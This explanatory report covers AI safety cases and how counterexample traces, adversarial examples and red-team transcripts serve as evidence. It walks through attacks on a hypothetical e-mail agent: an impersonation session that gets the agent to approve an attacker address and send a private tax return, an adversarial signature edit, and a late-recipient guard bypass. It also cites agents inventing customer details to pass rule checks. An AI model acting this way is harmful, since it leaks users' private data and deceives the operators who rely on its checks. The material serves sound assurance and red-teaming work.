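# Counterexamples, adversarial examples and red-team transcripts as evidence in AI safety cases

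## Safety cases and three kinds of recorded failure

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a reviewer, usually a regulator, decides whether to accept it. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to write them too, and much of the evidence they can offer comes from attempts to make their own systems fail.

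Searches for failures in AI systems can leave records. A verification tool may print a series of steps that breaks a rule. A search program may find an input that makes an AI model misbehave. Testers may keep a log of their attempts to trick an AI agent, which is an AI system that can use tools such as a mailbox or a file store as well as produce text. People who write and review safety cases disagree about what these records contribute and what follows when a search finds no failures.

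### From nuclear licensing to AI

The practice of writing safety cases comes from British nuclear regulation. In 1957 one of the plutonium production piles at Windscale caught fire, which led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). Under the later *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, nobody may install or operate a reactor on a site without a licence, and writing a safety case is a standard condition of that licence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965. Today the condition covers any operation that may affect safety, according to *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors. Under the guide, a safety case should set out a clear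 trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

Other industries mostly took up the idea after disasters. Wilkinson, an Australian offshore-safety official, traces the sequence in *Safety Cases* (2002). An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and an environmental disaster at Seveso in Italy followed in 1976. British regulations of 1984 then required manufacturers to write a safety report on their major hazards. In 1988, the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The inquiry made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018) note in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that the first was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation.

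Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit comes from the work of preparing the safety case. The operators of one 1970s platform noticed while writing theirs that long stretches of pressure-relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves, and they spent about £6 million fixing this. Wilkinson also thinks the system works only with a competent, independent regulator who can stop the activity.

AI developers borrowed the method largely because of this record. Feakins and colleagues find that two influential early papers on AI safety cases justify the choice by citing the industries that already use them. In an update to its safety policy, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a model with certain dangerous capabilities would go on general release only after an internal governance body had approved a safety case. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still includes a safety case in its review of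 such models, and lists red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, among the ways to test safeguards. Britain still has no outside regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found no legislative framework there for frontier AI safety and listed the absence of safety evidence before release among ten gaps.

The method has to be adapted for AI systems, because classical safety cases assume that engineers built the system to a precise design and can list in advance the ways it could fail. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it. Some failures appear only in tests that resemble real use. Their examples include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the AI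 system will read. A safety case for an AI system therefore has to rely more on testing than one for a reactor would.

Feakins and colleagues object that the AI literature presents a system as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the safety case.

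### One claim in two notations

The example is a hypothetical e-mail agent that reads its user's inbox, searches the user's files and sends replies. It must never send private data (anything in a folder the user has labelled private) to an untrusted recipient (anyone the user has not approved). An AI model chooses each action, and a guard, a small piece of ordinary software, checks the recipients of each draft against a list of approved addresses. The deployment is the whole system under assessment: the AI model, prompt, tools (here including the guard), permissions and environment.

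Safety engineers usually set out such a claim in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes its rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, a goal states a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals support it, and a solution refers to an item of evidence. Context specifies how to interpret a goal or strategy, and an assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Arrows connect these elements in a diagram and may not form a loop, so no goal can support itself.

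Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), which the London consultancy Adelard developed, has fewer parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is what the case is ultimately based on, and an argument explains why evidence or subclaims support the claim. The table gives the e-mail claim in both notations.

| Content | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never sends private data to an untrusted recipient | Goal | Claim |
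| Meaning of "private" and "untrusted"; version of the deployment | Context | Explanatory text attached to the claim |
| Consider each way in which private data can get into a message | Strategy | Argument |
| The agent never writes private data into the text of a message to an untrusted recipient | Goal | Subclaim |
| The agent never attaches a private file to a message to an untrusted recipient | Goal | Subclaim |
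| Data can leave the mailbox only as message text or as an attachment | Assumption | Assumption, which serves as evidence |
| Report on red-team sessions about message text | Solution | Evidence |
| Report from a verification tool on the handling of attachments | Solution | Evidence |

The diagram presents the two smaller goals as enough to establish the top one if the stated assumption holds, but it does not prove this. SCSC warns that using the notation does not make an argument true. If the agent can also write calendar invitations, for example, the assumption is false. Private data may then leak by a route that neither report covers, even if both reports are accurate.

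Practitioners differ over how much of the reasoning a case must spell out. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* treats the argument as optional where the audience will find the step obvious. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that gives evidence but no argument for its claim of no risk of novel cyberattack. Spelling out the argument seems right for test results, because a reader who doubts the claim will want to know why the failed attacks would have exposed a leak, and a folder of those attacks does not show this.

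### How each kind of record comes about

A failure trace is a recorded sequence of inputs, states or actions that ends in a breach of a stated requirement. The three kinds in this report come from different tools and different people.

A counterexample trace comes from formal verification. An engineer writes a formal model, meaning a mathematical description of the system that a tool can check, and a specification, which is the requirement in a formal language such as temporal logic. For the e-mail agent the specification could be

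□((send ∧ private) → trusted)

where □ means "at every step". In words: whenever a message goes out with private data in it, the user has approved every recipient. A model checker, one of the tools for this job, explores the states that the formal model can reach. If one of them breaks the specification, the tool prints the path that led there.

Suppose that on this path the agent attaches a private file to a draft for an approved colleague, and the guard checks the recipients and passes the draft. The agent then adds a second recipient, whom the user has not approved, and sends the message. The guard misses the second recipient because it checks too early.

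Replaying this trace on the formal model gives the same result every time. To replay it on the deployed system, an engineer has to turn each step into an action in a real mailbox, and may find that the mail program locks the recipient list after the check. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) shows how results from such tools can enter a safety argument automatically, for robot software whose control logic engineers have already written down as state machines. No comparable description exists for the AI model inside the e-mail agent, so a formal model of the agent has to simplify that part heavily or allow it to do anything.

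An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen so that an AI model gives a wrong or forbidden output. For example, a supplier's routine message asks when an invoice will be paid, and the model answers it properly. A search program then changes characters in the supplier's signature, keeps the changes that make a leak more likely, and stops when the model responds with a command to send the supplier the user's payroll file. The record consists of the original message, the altered one and the two outputs, and should also name the model's exact version and settings. Anyone with the same version can feed in the altered message again, but models often choose their words partly at random, so a careful tester repeats the input many times and reports how often the forbidden output appears. The record covers only the model's output, and the guard in the full deployment might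 have blocked the message.

A red-team transcript is the record of a session in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave, whether or not they succeed. In the invented session, a tester writes to the agent from a new address and poses as the user's accountant. The tester first asks for a filing deadline, then says the old address has closed and asks the agent to update the list of approved addresses, and finally asks for a tax return from the private folder. The agent has already added the new address to the list, so the guard lets it send the return. The user never approved the address, so sending the return breaks the requirement.

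A good transcript records every message, every tool call and the result of each call. Exact replay is still difficult. The testers can restore the mailbox and send the same messages, but if the agent answers the second one differently, the third may no longer make sense. They can usually still repeat the plan of attack. If the agent had refused at the second message, the testers would have a transcript but no failure trace.

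### What a failure refutes and what an empty search supports

The requirement on the e-mail agent is the universal claim that no run in R leaks, where R is the set of all runs that the deployment could produce within the stated context. A single leaking run in R makes the claim false, however many other runs are clean.

The failure must be genuine, however, meaning that the run belongs to R and breaches the requirement. A counterexample trace directly shows only a run of the formal model, and an adversarial example may show only what the AI model would have done without the guard. Either can refute a claim about what was tested, but refuting a claim about the deployment also requires showing that the same failure can happen there. The tax return went out through the deployment itself, so the red-team transcript already meets this condition, provided that the testers used the version and permissions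 described in the safety case.

A null result, in which a search finds no failure, is less conclusive than a counterexample, because tests often come back clean even when the safety claim is false. Suppose the agent leaks private text only when that text lies deep inside a long chain of forwarded messages. A thousand tests with single short messages would come back clean with or without this flaw, so they are no evidence against it. Fifty tests with long chains might be good evidence. How strongly a null result supports the claim depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed, which the number of tests alone does not determine.

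*Safety Justification Frameworks*, a paper on nuclear control software by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, recommends deliberately searching for evidence against a safety claim, and adds that confidence can increase if the search finds no serious problem. This advice is compatible with the complaint by Feakins and colleagues, because such a search may strengthen a case that has other support and still be too little to justify the case on its own.

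The asymmetry is sharpest for claims that something never happens, but the top claim of a safety case is usually weaker. "Acceptably safe" may allow for a rare, minor leak. A single leak then refutes the smaller claim that the agent never leaks, and whether the top claim survives depends on how much the argument relied on that smaller claim. Bishop and colleagues expect a challenge to lead to a change in the claim, a change in confidence, or both. The core symbols of GSN cannot represent a result that counts against a goal, although the 2021 standard added an extension for challenges.

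### Found, repaired and not found

Summaries of testing often fail to distinguish between finding a failure, finding and repairing one, and finding none. Suppose the developers of the e-mail agent confirm that the guard's early check is a flaw in the real software, so the claim is false for version 1. They move the check to the moment of sending and call the result version 2. When they replay the trace on version 2, the guard stops the message.

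They now know that version 2 withstands this one sequence of steps, but not whether it leaks in some other way or whether the repair has opened a new route. Finding out would take a new search, and only a new search that found nothing would be a null result for version 2. A release note saying that testers found twelve leaks and developers fixed them all can easily be mistaken for a null result. No known leaks remain, but that would also be true if testing had stopped after the repairs. Similarly, the modification to the pipework on Wilkinson's oil platform dealt with the hazard that the operators had noticed but not with any they had missed.

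For the claim about the e-mail agent, the possible results come to this:

| Kind of record | Failure found | No failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample trace | The formal model breaks the specification. The deployment does too if it can follow the same steps. | The formal model meets the specification in every state that the tool covered. |
| Adversarial example | The AI model gives a forbidden output for this input. The deployment leaks if the guard lets the message through. | This search method, with this much computing time, reached no input that causes a forbidden output. |
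| Red-team transcript | The deployment, as the testers had it, leaked in this session. | These testers, with this access and this much time, did not get the deployment to leak. |

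## The view that a recorded failure is evidence against a safety claim

On one view, a recorded failure is evidence against a safety claim. Developers who find and repair a leak in their e-mail agent should therefore still show the reviewer the trace in the safety case, next to the claim it contradicts, and respond to it. Support for this view comes largely from safety cases whose developers looked only for favorable evidence.

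### Why the authors should not choose what to show

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that leaking fuel had met a hot pipe. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without alarming anyone. The aircraft's safety case still called it safe, although it had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. An extract from the inquiry report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* attributes this to the assumption, among those involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

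Haddon-Cave lists a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases. One is that they become self-fulfilling prophecies, because they are written to show that equipment is safe when they should be used to examine why it might not be. The inquiry therefore recommended renaming them "risk cases".

People tend to look for evidence that supports a conclusion they already hold and ignore the rest, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) attributes the same complaint to Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. According to this criticism, a good safety case must also include a study of why the system may be unsafe. For the e-mail agent, that means trying to make it leak. Researchers who work on safety cases largely accept the point. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections, such as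 the charge that people write safety cases only at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible.

Even an honest author has a reason to report failures, because a count of passes means little to a reader who does not know about them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, consider a safety case claiming that a system passed some number of tests. Almost any system will eventually reach that number if failures along the way do not count. The claim is informative only if it includes that the passes were consecutive and that the testers saw no other failures.

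This matters especially for frontier AI, because the developer usually holds the test logs. At Google DeepMind, the body that approves the safety case is also internal. A reviewer who depends on the developer for the logs can hardly discover on their own that a trace is missing.

### Challenges in GSN

Version 3 of the GSN standard added a "dialectic extension" for challenges. The Safety Critical Systems Club slides that introduced it, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), refer to Haddon-Cave's criticisms about bias.

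The main addition is a dashed arrow that means "challenges". It can start only from a goal or a solution, but it can end at any element, including a strategy or a context note, or at any arrow between elements. A cross over an element or an arrow marks it as defeated.

The counterexample trace for the e-mail agent, in which the agent adds an unapproved recipient after the guard's check, can serve as an example. The diagram contains the goal that the agent never attaches a private file to a message to an untrusted recipient. An engineer would proceed as follows:

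1. The engineer adds a counter-goal: "The agent can send a private file to an address added after the guard's check." The trace goes beneath it as a solution, and a dashed arrow runs from the counter-goal to the attachment goal. Nothing has a cross yet, so the challenge is unresolved.
2. A colleague suspects that the mail program locks the recipient list after the check. The colleague adds this as a second counter-goal, with a dashed arrow to the first. This is a challenge to a challenge.
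3. The two replay the steps in a real mailbox. If the mail program blocks the late recipient, they put a cross on the first counter-goal and the attachment goal survives. The diagram should then state that the goal depends on the lock.
4. If the file goes out, they put the cross on the colleague's counter-goal instead. The first counter-goal stands, and the attachment goal gets a cross.
5. They decide what to do about the top goal, that the agent never sends private data to an untrusted recipient. A leak by attachment is a leak, so this goal needs a cross as well.

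The notation would also let the engineer draw the arrow straight from the trace to the attachment goal, but readers would then have to work out for themselves what the trace shows, so the counter-goal is worth adding.

GSN has no rule for adding the last cross. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, quote the standard as leaving how defeat spreads to "expert judgement". In the diagramming software that *Dialectic Extension* documents, users also mark each defeated element by hand. The standard lets practitioners decide whether to keep a resolved challenge in the final diagram. The developers of version 2 of the agent, whose guard checks at the moment of sending, could keep the old challenge with a cross through it or delete it.

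### Claim, evidence and inference

A defeater is a reason for doubt, and there are three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust a piece of evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not establish the claim, even if the evidence is sound and the claim is true.

Not everyone separates all three types. Bloomfield and Rushby name only rebutting and undercutting defeaters and count inadequate evidence as undercutting. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two types in GSN. A separate name for the third type is useful for test records because the remedies differ. Testers need to correct a faulty report or repeat the tests, whereas a gap in the inference requires a different kind of test.

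One trace can produce any of the three, depending on what the engineers learn from it. Suppose the safety case also cites a report of 200 attachment tests that found no leak. If the engineers replay the trace and the private file reaches the unapproved address, the trace rebuts the attachment goal despite those tests.

Suppose instead that the mail program blocks the late recipient. During the replay, the engineers notice that the scoring program recorded "no leak" as soon as the guard passed a draft, without checking the outgoing mail. It would have missed any later leak, such as one through a file the agent swapped in after the draft passed. This undermines the report. The goal may still be true, but the 200 results no longer support it.

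In a third version, the scoring is sound and the report is accurate, but none of the 200 tests involved changing a draft after the check, which is the situation in which the formal model leaks. The trace then undercuts the inference from the report to the goal. In GSN, the dashed arrow would point to the goal in the first version, the solution in the second, and the arrow joining them in the third.

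### Sustaining and refuting a defeater

In CAE, a defeater can point to the claim, argument or evidence that it attacks. Assurance 2.0, the stricter form of CAE that Bloomfield and Rushby propose, adds rules for handling the defeater once it has been raised, which Bloomfield and colleagues set out in detail.

A defeater begins as a bare doubt, such as "something may be wrong with the guard". Investigators then build a small case beneath it, with its own claims and evidence. If the doubt proves justified, they have sustained the defeater, and the authors must change the safety case and perhaps the system. If it proves mistaken, they have refuted the defeater and the original argument stands. They may keep the refuted defeater as commentary for later readers with the same worry.

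Those making the safety case can also accept a sustained defeater as a residual doubt if they judge the risk small enough and write down why. For the e-mail agent, they might accept that an approved recipient could forward a private file to someone else. They could hardly accept the late-recipient leak in the same way, because the guard is meant to prevent such leaks.

Each claim is true, false or unsupported. An ordinary defeater makes its target claim unsupported if investigators have sustained the defeater or if nobody has investigated it yet. This holds however much favourable evidence the claim has. The e-mail agent's developers could not make up for an unanswered trace by running another thousand clean tests; they would have to address the trace.

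The subclaims together imply the claim above them, but that claim may still be true if one of them is false. If "never leaks" is false, for example, "acceptably safe" loses its support but is not disproved. Sometimes a false subclaim does make the claim above it false, as with the attachment goal and the agent's top goal. Assurance 2.0 handles such cases with the exact defeater, which states the negation of its target and, if sustained, makes the target false. Exact defeaters are also used in eliminative argumentation, which supports a claim by refuting the reasons for doubting it. In 2024, Assurance 2.0's own software did not yet implement this part of the rules.

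Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a counter-case, a complete case for the negation of the top claim. For the e-mail agent, its top claim would be that some run sends private data to an untrusted recipient. They would have a different team write it, since that team may think of objections the first team missed. The second team has the easier task, because one strong defeater is enough to establish the counter-claim.

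The team can begin by attacking every claim in the original case and defending every defeater that its authors say they have dealt with. In the e-mail case, the unsupported assumption about how data can leave the mailbox would be an obvious target. A fully independent team may also raise objections unrelated to the original argument. Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated how useful the method was when they proposed it.

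Hawkins would have the people writing a safety case look for counter-arguments and counter-evidence after adding each layer of claims, before they go further. Hawkins thinks existing notations are good enough and that better practice will help more than new symbols. This approach takes less work than a counter-case and catches problems while the design can still change. But it leaves much of the early search to people who want the system to pass, although Hawkins also provides for independent review.

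### What a usable challenge records

A challenge that says only "attachments may leak" gives nobody much to investigate. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, complain that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, drew 16 criteria for documenting a defeater from them, and turned these into a form. With the main fields filled in for the counterexample trace, a card might read:

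| Field | Entry for the e-mail agent |
|---|---|
| Affected node | The agent never attaches a private file to a message to an untrusted recipient |
| Source | Trace from a model checker, replayed in a real mailbox |
| Trigger | The agent adds a recipient after the guard's check |
| Underlying assumption | The mail program allows changes to the recipient list until the message goes out |
| Severity | High: the recipient gets the whole file |
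| Frequency | Unknown: the trace shows that the leak is possible, not how often it happens |
| Scope | Version 1, all messages with attachments |
| Mitigation | Version 2 checks recipients at the moment of sending |
| Residual risk | Other routes, which the replay did not test |
| Status | Mitigated in version 2 |

The card also has fields for who raised the defeater and what expertise they had. A diagram has little room for all this information, but a reviewer needs much of it to tell whether a repair matches the failure.

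The published example concerns a drone that must detect nearby aircraft. Its sensors disagreed under certain conditions, and the problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed repair is not available on all airframes, so the card lists the risk of missing an aircraft as unresolved and leaves the status "open". The paper's text attaches the defeater to claim G1.2, but the card lists the claim as C3.2. In a large safety case, a mismatch like this could lead the reviewer to the wrong claim.

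An earlier paper by the same group, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), helps with finding defeaters by sorting them into seven categories: logical fallacies, operating context, validity of evidence, requirements, system structure, adversaries, and uncertainty. One of the fallacies is ignoring counter-evidence, such as arguing that a drone is safe because it passed the standard tests while leaving out its failures in real conditions.

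The list would prompt different questions about the e-mail agent's safety case. The tester who posed as the user's accountant belongs under adversaries, and the 200 tests that never changed a draft after the check belong under validity of evidence. The guard's early check could go under requirements or structure, and the paper acknowledges that its categories overlap. The taxonomy is drawn from only six safety arguments in ten papers, including some of the researchers' own work on drones. It is a reasonable checklist for finding defeaters, but it cannot show which are most common, least of all in AI agents.

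### How much a challenge weighs, and who closes it

Critics can object that recording a challenge does very little to resolve it. A GSN diagram uses the same dashed arrow for a doubtful trace as for a confirmed leak, and the notation has no rule for when an answer to a challenge is good enough.

Assurance 2.0 has a partial reply on weight. Bloomfield and Rushby compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

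(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

where e is the evidence, c the claim and ¬c its negation. It runs from 1, for the strongest support, through 0, for evidence that does not discriminate, to −1.

Let c be the claim that the deployment never leaks an attachment. A confirmed leak is impossible if c is true, so P(e | c) is 0 and the measure is −1, however rare the leak. A trace that exists only in the formal model is weaker evidence. If the engineers put the chance of such a trace at 0.4 for a safe deployment and 0.8 for an unsafe one, the measure is about −0.33. Replaying the trace is worthwhile because a confirmed leak would refute c, while a failure to reproduce the leak could remove the challenge.

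These probabilities are judgements, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough grades such as low, medium and high rather than numbers. The measure also leaves out harm. A leaked lunch menu refutes the claim that a system never leaks information as completely as a leaked tax return does, so the card needs a separate entry for severity.

The reply on closure is firmer because, under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a claim remains unsupported until someone refutes the defeater, changes the case to remove the problem, or accepts the doubt with a written reason. But the developers who apply these rules may be too lenient. Haddon-Cave cites safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning about the "apologetic" safety case, whose authors admit that something does not quite work and then explain why this is fine. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors record many trivial defeaters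 and leave out or misclassify the serious ones.

An outside reviewer can catch some of this, but only with access to the record. Bloomfield and colleagues report disagreement over whether reviewers should see the defeaters. One colleague holds that a safety argument is "a brief, not a debate", and their software can show resolved defeaters or hide them to make the argument easier to follow. But when a system's developer also ran the tests, the case for showing them seems stronger. A reviewer who saw only the finished diagram for version 2 of the e-mail agent would not know that version 1 had leaked, and would have no particular reason to ask whether anything else can change between the guard's check and sending.

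## The view that finding and removing failures supports a safety claim

The trace in which the e-mail agent leaks a private file counts against version 1. Once the developers have repaired the guard, they may want the same trace to count in favour of version 2, because they found and fixed a way for the agent to fail. Eliminative argumentation, which works by refuting doubts, supports this, but a list of repaired bugs is not enough.

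### Confidence as the removal of doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) set out the method at Carnegie Mellon University in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. They took the idea from Francis Bacon, who argued in 1620 that a list of favourable instances does little to support a general rule, and from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who made Bacon's idea more precise. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, retells Cohen's example of the biologist von Frisch, who wanted to know whether bees can tell colours apart. Bees returned to a source of sugar on blue card, but they might have been recognising its shape or smell. Repeating the trial would have added little, so von Frisch varied the shape and smell to test those explanations.

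Engineers using the method list the reasons to doubt a safety claim (its defeaters) and try to remove each one with evidence or argument. If they have identified n doubts and removed i, their confidence in the claim is i|n, read as "i out of n". The score can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2|4 means that two doubts remain, while 1|2 would mean that only one does. A score of 0|4 means that the engineers have not yet removed any doubts, which is different from showing that the claim is false.

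Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the count with a program made of four blocks of code. Any block might contain an error so gross that every run through the block would reveal it. One successful test that runs three of the blocks gives a score of 3|4. A second successful test of the same three blocks leaves the score unchanged because it removes no further doubt.

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) gives an example closer to red teaming. The claim that a medical device's keypad markings are unambiguous is supported in part by logs in which no user made an error. These logs support the claim only by removing particular doubts about it. The paper accepts that there were enough trials, but the users or the conditions of use may have been atypical. It therefore scores the claim 4|6, meaning that four of six doubts have been removed and these two remain.

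### A repair that removes one doubt and raises another

Suppose the e-mail agent's developers begin with four doubts about the claim that it never attaches a private file to a message for an untrusted recipient. They remove two by testing version 1. They then confirm the late-recipient leak, and in version 2 they move the guard's check to the moment of sending.

While working on the repair, an engineer notices that the guard now stops messages that are already in the outbox. The mail program may retry a stopped message an hour later without calling the guard. Nobody had reason to think of this while the guard checked only drafts.

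| Doubt about the attachment claim | Version 1 | Version 2, just repaired | Version 2, old tests repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unapproved recipient joins after the guard's check | Confirmed | Removed | Removed |
| The guard accepts an address that is one letter off | Removed | Open | Removed |
| The guard overlooks blind-copy recipients | Removed | Open | Removed |
| The list of approved addresses is out of date | Open | Open | Open |
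| The mail program resends a stopped message without the guard | Not yet raised | Open | Open |
| Doubts removed | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The score falls immediately after the repair because the earlier tests were run on version 1. Goodenough and colleagues list "the test results are not for the current system" among the typical reasons to distrust test evidence, and every repair creates this doubt. Repeating the old tests on the repaired version raises the score to 3|5. That leaves two doubts unresolved, as there were at the start, although the developers have closed a real leak and know of a risk they had missed.

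Graydon, a NASA researcher, objects to treating these scores as numbers. Cohen ranked the tests for each kind of hypothesis, with each test including the ones before it, and i was the rank of the last test that the hypothesis passed. Goodenough and colleagues replaced the rank with a count in which every doubt counts equally. The score then depends on how people divide up their doubts. Graydon cites an example from Goodenough and colleagues' 2012 report in which the same evidence scores either 1|2 or 3|4. The e-mail developers could replace the doubt about misspelt addresses with 26 doubts, one for each letter of the alphabet, and raise their score from 3|5 to 28|30.

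Goodenough and colleagues reply that people should focus on the remaining doubts, of which there are two under either count, and leave trivial doubts off the list. This supports keeping the list but does not justify the score. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method does not define how much confidence each removed doubt adds.

The main alternative is to use probabilities, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) do in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. However, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that they have advised using such figures only for comparisons, such as deciding which part of an argument needs more work, rather than as absolute measures. For a reviewer of the e-mail agent, knowing which two doubts remain open is more useful than either kind of score.

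### What a repair has to show

The table takes it for granted that the repair removed the first doubt. Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, developers who have changed a system in response to a confirmed defeater can either build a new argument that refutes it for the changed system or mark it as "addressed" by hand. The second option is convenient, but it leaves the reviewer to trust the developers' judgement. A repaired failure should count in favour of version 2 only if the developers can show four things:

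1. They understand the cause. They can explain why the file leaked and predict when it would leak again. If they put the early check back into version 2, the trace should succeed, and if they undo some unrelated change, it should still fail.
2. They have removed the whole class of failure. The class here is every way in which an unapproved address can join the recipients after the guard's check. Suppose the user has approved a group address, and the mail program replaces it with the group's members just before delivery. Version 2 would stop the original trace and still send the file to a member whom the user never approved.
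3. The repair has broken nothing else. The developers have repeated the earlier safety tests on version 2, along with a set of ordinary tasks.
4. Someone has searched version 2 afresh, using at least the method that found the first leak and knowing what the repair changed.

Ordinary tasks belong in the third condition because a guard can prevent leaks by stopping legitimate work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a paper on guards for AI agents, cites an experiment that replayed recorded runs through general-purpose monitors. The monitors flagged about 70% of the attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. Users who lose that much work to false alarms have a reason to turn the guard off.

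The first two conditions are easier to meet for the guard than for the AI model. The guard is ordinary software, so an engineer can point to the line that runs too early. If the developers instead retrain the model to refuse requests from the false accountant, they may have no comparable explanation of why it used to agree or which other requests it will now refuse. Retraining can also change unrelated behaviour, so the developers would have to repeat far more of the old tests.

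### Blocking unsafe actions in tool-using agents

One experiment suggests that a large number of blocked actions gives a safety case little support. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. The agents had to follow rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing an order. In one of the three set-ups, the agent's actions took effect immediately. In the other two, the same AI model, given different instructions, acted as a verifier that examined each action first and could send it back for revision. One verifier's instructions also included the company's rules. The experiment covered 2,970 runs with two fairly small open models.

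With GPT-OSS-20B, the verifier caught 94.1% of the unsafe actions the agent proposed in the retail tasks. But with the rule-aware verifier, that agent completed only 0.6% of those tasks correctly without breaking a rule, and another 20.9% by breaking one. Across all combinations of model, verifier and company, the share of tasks completed safely ranged from 0 to 5.3% and was below 5% in all but one.

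*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, attributes this result to agents finding other unsafe routes. The original study gives this some support. Made-up customer or order details accounted for over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the retail tasks. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent entered "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted them. Sah and colleagues note that checking whether such details came from a real record is difficult for a verifier that only reads text.

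But other routes are only part of the explanation. Even without a verifier, the agents completed only 0 to 2.6% of tasks safely, so blocking did not cause the low figures. The agents also failed to find a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions. The experiment let an action through after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 runs and made almost no difference to the results.

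Dantas and colleagues say that the finding rests on a single study and needs independent replication. They also use "verifier tax" for the whole pattern, whereas Sah and colleagues mean the overhead of checking, which roughly doubled or tripled the text the models processed. The percentages may be quite different for larger models, but the distinction between actions and tasks will still matter. The developers of the e-mail agent should report how many complete tasks end without a leak, because counting the messages that the guard stopped leaves out what the agent did next.

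### Doubts that nobody has listed

The main objection to eliminative argumentation is that the list of doubts may be incomplete. Bloomfield and colleagues put the problem in terms of logic. Suppose the developers have listed reasons r₁ to rₙ, any of which would make the agent unsafe:

(r₁ or r₂ or … or rₙ) → unsafe

Refuting every reason on a list of reasons why an agent might be unsafe does not show that the agent is safe, since something else could make it unsafe. Inferring safety would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, like concluding that a person is healthy because they have neither measles nor flu. The inference is valid only if the list is complete, meaning that the agent is unsafe only when one of the listed reasons holds. Bloomfield and colleagues say that this claim needs careful justification.

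Goodenough and colleagues, who support the method, accept that nobody will ever identify all potential defeaters, because a system's surroundings may change and people may use it in ways its designers never imagined. They respond by including the possibility of a missed defeater as a doubt in the argument itself. The keypad argument, for instance, includes the possibility that the engineers overlooked a relevant design error.

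Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, also ask for a separate argument that the list is nearly complete. The argument might be that experienced people compiled the list with a systematic method. Any remaining doubt then goes into the case as a residual doubt, visible to the reader. Later evidence, such as reports of misbehaviour in field trials, can also count against the system by making a doubt more credible.

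This reply is fair, partly because a conventional safety case has the same gap. The usual argument in such a case is that engineers have dealt with every listed hazard, and Bloomfield and colleagues themselves say that nobody can declare a hazard analysis perfect. But the reply rests on how carefully people searched, which doesn't show how much they missed. It also relies on experience, which few people have with a new kind of AI agent.

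### Estimating what remains undiscovered

The failures that testers have found give some information about the ones they have missed. If nearly every new session turns up a new type of failure, many more probably remain. If the same few types keep coming up, the testers may have found most of what their search method can find.

Suppose testers run n independent sessions and sort the leaks they find into types. If s types occur exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next session will show a new type is s/n. Alan Turing developed the estimate, and Good published it in 1953 (*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, 2025).

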